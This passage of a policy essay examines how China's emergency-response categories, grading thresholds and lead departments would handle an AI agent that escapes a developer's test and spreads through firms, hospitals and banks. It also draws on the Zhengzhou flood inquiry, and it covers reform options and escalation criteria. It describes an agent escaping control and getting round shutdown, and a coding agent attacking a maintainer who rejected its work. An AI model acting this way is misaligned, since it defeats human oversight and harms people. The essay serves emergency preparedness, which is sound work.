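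| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | A false rumour spreads that banks are infected; customers withdraw 9 billion yuan from three regional banks | Financial incident, alongside the cyber incident | Financial regulators and the MPS for the panic; the CAC for the programs |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | Logs show that the agent escaped from a foreign company's test | Still a cyber incident, arguably also foreign-related | The CAC, unless state security takes over |

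On Monday the cyber label is correct but does little good. Each of the twelve companies has lost far less than the CAC's 5 million yuan threshold for the third grade, so none has to report to the CAC, although their losses total 8.4 million yuan. Any company that treats the intrusion as an emergency reports it to its own county. The agent would be easiest to remove on Monday, but nobody can see that all twelve companies have the same problem.

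The hospital outage gets a higher grade because it affects more than 100,000 people. The provincial CAC must receive a report by 7 a.m. on Tuesday. If the hospital group counts as critical infrastructure, the police and the health authorities must receive it by 4 a.m. instead.

Health officials could also classify the event as a public health emergency, since that category, the third, includes anything that seriously affects the public's life and health. They would have a fairly strong case if patients died because doctors could not see their test results. The health authorities would have to move patients to other hospitals under either label. But calling the whole event a public health emergency would give the lead to people who cannot trace a program through a network. It would be better to keep the cyber label and run a health response alongside it.

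At this stage the city wants its hospitals open, and the quickest way to reopen them is to wipe the machines and restore the backups. That can hamper the investigation by destroying the evidence of how the agent got in, which the twelve companies and other hospitals need.

By Wednesday there is a second emergency, a bank run. The agent has not touched a bank, but a bank run is a financial incident whatever its cause. The MPS coordinates major social security incidents, while the central bank has the cash and the expertise. The CAC loses some of its control over what the public hears. It would want to publish a description of the programs, perhaps with a coloured warning, so that other hospitals could search for them. Officials trying to calm depositors would prefer to say little, and social security incidents, the fourth category, have no coloured warnings. If those officials prevail, hospitals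 in other cities may get the description days late.

A national command body could settle this quickly, for instance by sending the description privately to hospitals while the central bank reassured depositors. The leadership would probably set one up on Wednesday, because a run on three banks would get its attention when Monday's twelve small intrusions would not. The body could then use the measures for accidents against the programs and those for social security incidents against the panic.

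Friday's discovery changes which departments want the case but not what the agent did, so the cyber label still fits best. The Foreign Ministry would have a role, and the Ministry of State Security, whose minister has warned about American models, could see the event as an attack on critical infrastructure. The responders would need the foreign developer's logs and its help in removing the agent. If investigators treated the developer as a suspected spy and the programs as secret evidence, the responders could lose that help for weeks.

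If the developer were American, officials could try the new US-China channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so an official in either country might doubt that the leaders meant the channel to cover an ordinary agent from a failed test.

The response could also end too early in some places. Under section 3.3.6 of the National Plan, whoever starts an emergency response ends it. The hospital's city could end its response on Thursday, once appointments were working again, while copies of the agent were still running in the two provinces where it first appeared.

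### How an inquiry divided the Zhengzhou floods

Chinese investigators have already had to sort one disaster into several kinds of event. On 20 July 2021, extreme rain flooded Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The floods that month left 398 people dead or missing in Henan, 380 of them in Zhengzhou. Fourteen died on Line 5 of the city's metro.

People questioned the natural explanation almost immediately. The following week, Zhao wrote in *A flood of questions* that bad weather or bad luck would be an easy explanation, and asked why Line 5 in particular had flooded. Zhao pointed to a drainage ditch near the line's rail yard that had been covered with concrete slabs months earlier.

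The State Council sent a team to investigate the "7·20" rainstorm disaster in Zhengzhou, and the team reported in January 2022. It explains its findings in Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022). The team gave the disaster one overall label and classified several events within it separately.

| Event | Harm | The team's label |
|---|---|---|
| The storm and floods as a whole | 380 dead or missing in Zhengzhou | Particularly major natural disaster |
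| Flooding of metro Line 5 | 14 deaths | Responsibility event (责任事件) |
| Flooding of a road tunnel | 6 deaths, 247 vehicles under water | Responsibility event |
| Overflow at the Guojiazui reservoir | 98,000 people evacuated | Law-breaking event |
| Explosion at an aluminium plant | 5 deaths | Secondary accident |

In the metro case, the team accepted that the rain had started the flood. It also found that the metro company had made mistakes in directing trains, that the design of a rail yard had been changed in breach of the rules, and that poor checks had let a badly built flood wall through. The official English account on the website of China's State Council calls the metro and tunnel deaths "liability accidents", but the Chinese word, 事件, is broader than "accident" and does not place the deaths in the accidents category. For the aluminium plant, the team did use the word for accident,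 事故.

Ten days after the Zhengzhou flood, sudden rain in Guangzhou brought down a flood wall at an unfinished metro entrance, and water poured into the station. Six stations closed for seven hours, and the direct loss was 911,500 yuan. In the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州地铁二十一号线神舟路站“7·30”在建出入口挡水墙倒塌致地铁进水一般事故调查报告*, investigators classed this as a work-safety accident for which people were responsible, with the rain as its trigger. Rainwater had also broken through a wall into the metro in Zhengzhou, but the deaths there remained classed as part of a natural disaster.

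Classifying the whole event as a natural disaster affected who investigated it. If the metro flood had been treated as a separate work-safety accident, its 14 deaths would have made it "major", the second-highest of four grades, under Zhengzhou's own rules on accidents, and the province would normally have led the inquiry. There was no established national procedure for investigating a natural disaster on this scale, so the State Council had to set up an investigation with the Party leadership's approval. The team described it as the first of its kind. Because the team was investigating the whole disaster, it could examine the city government's decisions as well as the metro company's.

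The authorities still punished people for accidents that happened during the event, even though it was labelled a natural disaster. Police arrested eight company employees on suspicion of crimes such as causing a major liability accident, and 89 officials were disciplined or detained. The labels also gave some officials a reason to cheat. The team found that the local township had not honestly reported why the five people at the aluminium plant died, and had improperly used reconstruction subsidies to compensate their families.

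The city had four command bodies with overlapping duties, covering floods and drought, urban flooding, weather disasters and geological disasters. In the team's words, everyone was in charge and nobody did the job fully. All four dealt with natural disasters, so agreeing on the category would not have settled which body should lead. The same problem could arise in an AI emergency within the accidents category, where cyber incidents and work-safety accidents have different lead departments.

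Investigators could treat an escaped agent as the Guangzhou team treated the rain, as the trigger of an event for which people may still be responsible. In the invented case, they could call the whole event a cyber incident and classify the hospital outage separately if the hospital had ignored basic precautions. The Zhengzhou team's method would help because it distinguished what nobody could have prevented from what officials failed to do, and missing standards from a failure to carry out assigned duties. The second distinction would matter for a developer whose sandbox had failed, because TC260's guidance on sandboxes is not binding.

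The comparison has an obvious weakness because the rain was natural, whereas a company built or ran the agent. The inquiry would have to examine that company first. An inquiry also comes too late to help the responders; in Zhengzhou, the findings took six months.

### Adding AI to the list, or to the CAC's duties

The simplest reform would be to name AI incidents in the National Plan's list of accidents, as its drafters did with cyber incidents in 2025. The Central Committee and the State Council could do this without changing the law. The change would help most with events that the cyber definition misses, such as an office agent that sends payments to the wrong accounts, or copies of a model that fill their developer's machines.

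But the cyber entry works because the CAC has definitions, thresholds and deadlines to go with it. With an AI entry that lacked these, officials would know which category to choose, but not who must report, when, or how serious the event is. In the invented case, an AI entry would change nothing on Monday, because the twelve companies would still see only unfamiliar programs.

Widening the CAC's remit in section 2.1 to cover AI emergencies would be more useful. A developer would know which central body to tell about an escaped agent, and the CAC would have a clear reason to compare reports from different provinces. If the remit also covered serious hidden dangers, it would help in the capability case too. But the CAC cannot move patients, calm depositors or inspect factory robots, so it would still have to share the work from Tuesday onwards.

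The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns Australia against falling back on its cyber crisis arrangements, arguing that they suit neither the threats nor the people and response methods involved in an AI crisis. The article describes China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That is generous, because the National Plan mentions AI only as something to monitor. In practice, China would also fall back on its cyber arrangements.

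A third possibility is to classify by consequence, whatever the cause. Officials already do this when a rumour starts a riot or contaminated food poisons people at a school. This approach sends the right rescuers to the right place without anyone having to prove that an AI was involved. In the invented case, however, the label would change from computers to hospitals to banks in three days while the agent stayed the same, and copies of the agent on idle machines would have no label.

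Weng similarly argues that research on AI risk concentrates on the process and the outcome and neglects the source of the danger. Weng proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and spare capacity for failures. Officials would have to arrange all of these before there were any consequences to classify.

### A fifth category and the draft AI laws

Adding a fifth category for AI emergencies would be the most ambitious change. Lawmakers could give these emergencies their own warnings, control measures and lead department, which would stay in place throughout an event. They would have to amend Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law and then revise the many articles that assign duties and powers for particular categories.

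A category for AI would also need a definition of an AI emergency. Most hospitals, factories and banks will soon use software with AI in it, so a loose definition would cover almost any failure. A strict one would require officials to establish early that an AI system had caused the event, which is often the hardest thing to find out. In the invented case, the first responders would still initially be dealing with a cyber incident.

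*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, criticises proposals that treat AI as a single thing and ignore differences in its stage of development, its abilities and where people use it. The essay is about AI regulation in general, but the criticism applies well to an emergency category that would group a trading agent, a runaway robot and a model that helps make pathogens, because each would need different responders.

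A fifth category would not solve the capability case either. A test result would still be a hidden danger, because no event would have occurred.

Lawmakers have shown little sign of wanting this change. They kept the four categories when they revised the Emergency Response Law in 2024. Before the escapes of 2026, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that an international relations scholar at Tongji University wants existential risks from AI treated as a national security issue, which would take the most serious cases out of the emergency categories.

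A general AI law could settle some of these questions by naming a central department to run AI emergencies, which would bring them under the same exception to county command as nuclear accidents. This would be more useful than adding a fifth category, because the department would have the authority to act across provinces however the event was classified.

Chinese scholars have been drafting such a law for years. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an early version in August 2023. Concordia AI had it translated as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Another group's draft appeared in English as Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The translators' summary highlights liability for misuse of AI tools and the use of copyrighted material for training. A 2025 update of an expert draft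 added whistleblower protection, which could help an employee report an escaped AI agent that the company wanted to hide.

In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published version 1.0 of their own draft. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, introduces the draft with questions about training on artists' work, wrong answers from language models and face-swapped videos. Scholars told Caixin that it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many pre-launch procedures. Those complaints may make drafters reluctant to add emergency duties, although a single reporting line for AI emergencies could replace several existing ones.

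Zhang Linghan, a lead author of one of the expert drafts, does not think China should rush to pass a single AI law. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang favours adding AI provisions to other laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, as lawmakers revise them. The same approach would suit emergencies. Officials could add AI provisions to the cyber, work-safety and health plans that responders already use, instead of waiting for a new category.

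A special plan for AI emergencies seems better than a fifth category, and much quicker to introduce. Section 5.1 of the National Plan already counts plans for protecting important infrastructure and securing major events as special or departmental plans, though neither subject belongs to a single category. An AI plan could name one coordinator, set out when that coordinator should bring in the health, financial and security authorities, and keep the four categories for everything else. Under section 5.2, the lead drafters would have to clear it with the MEM, which checks that national plans fit together.

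### Acting on signs before choosing a label

These reforms would have little effect on Monday unless officials had some way of knowing that the twelve small intrusions were urgent. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and warning signs, that governments consider mandatory reporting, and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures.

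*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed rules of this kind, with eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation even if nobody has yet been harmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

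Another criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, as European rules for banks' computer failures do. In the hypothetical case, officials would then assess a single incident with losses of 8.4 million yuan, which is enough to put it in the third grade on Monday.

Gomez and colleagues left intent and the affected industry out of their criteria. Responders can rarely establish intent at the start, and neither determines whether an incident needs escalating. Both matter under the Chinese categories, because intent helps separate a crime from an accident and the affected industry often determines the lead department. Officials could settle both questions later if they had a separate rule for raising the alarm.

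When the researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents, five needed escalation, two needed an alert and three needed no international response. Only one of the ten was a loss-of-control incident, in which a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. That incident needed only an alert under the criteria, and nobody had identified the agent's operator. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

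Their criteria also start with whether AI was a cause, which the twelve companies could not have said on Monday. The developer is most likely to know but has the least reason to report it, a problem that Gomez and colleagues call "detection asymmetry". They conclude that reporting should be mandatory.

China could adopt most of this without choosing a new label. The National Plan's early-reporting duty already applies whatever the current grade, and section 1.3 lets the State Council or a department it chooses set the grading standards. Those standards could include a short list of signs that always count as a possible major emergency, such as:

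- a developer that cannot account for all the running copies of its agent;
- an agent that has got round an attempt to shut it down;
- the same unexplained program in several unconnected organisations.

Officials could spot only the last sign without the developer's help. For the others, an AI law or binding regulation would have to require developers to report within hours and penalize those that don't.

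County offices would soon stop reading reports if every odd program had to be reported. Gomez and colleagues suggest useful limits. They consider escalation before harm justified when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and its results. An agent spreading through other firms' machines could meet all three conditions. A dangerous model that exists only on its developer's servers does not, because the company has time to secure it, so a test result would normally be handled under the rules on hidden dangers. Theft of that model's weights would be reason enough to raise the alarm.
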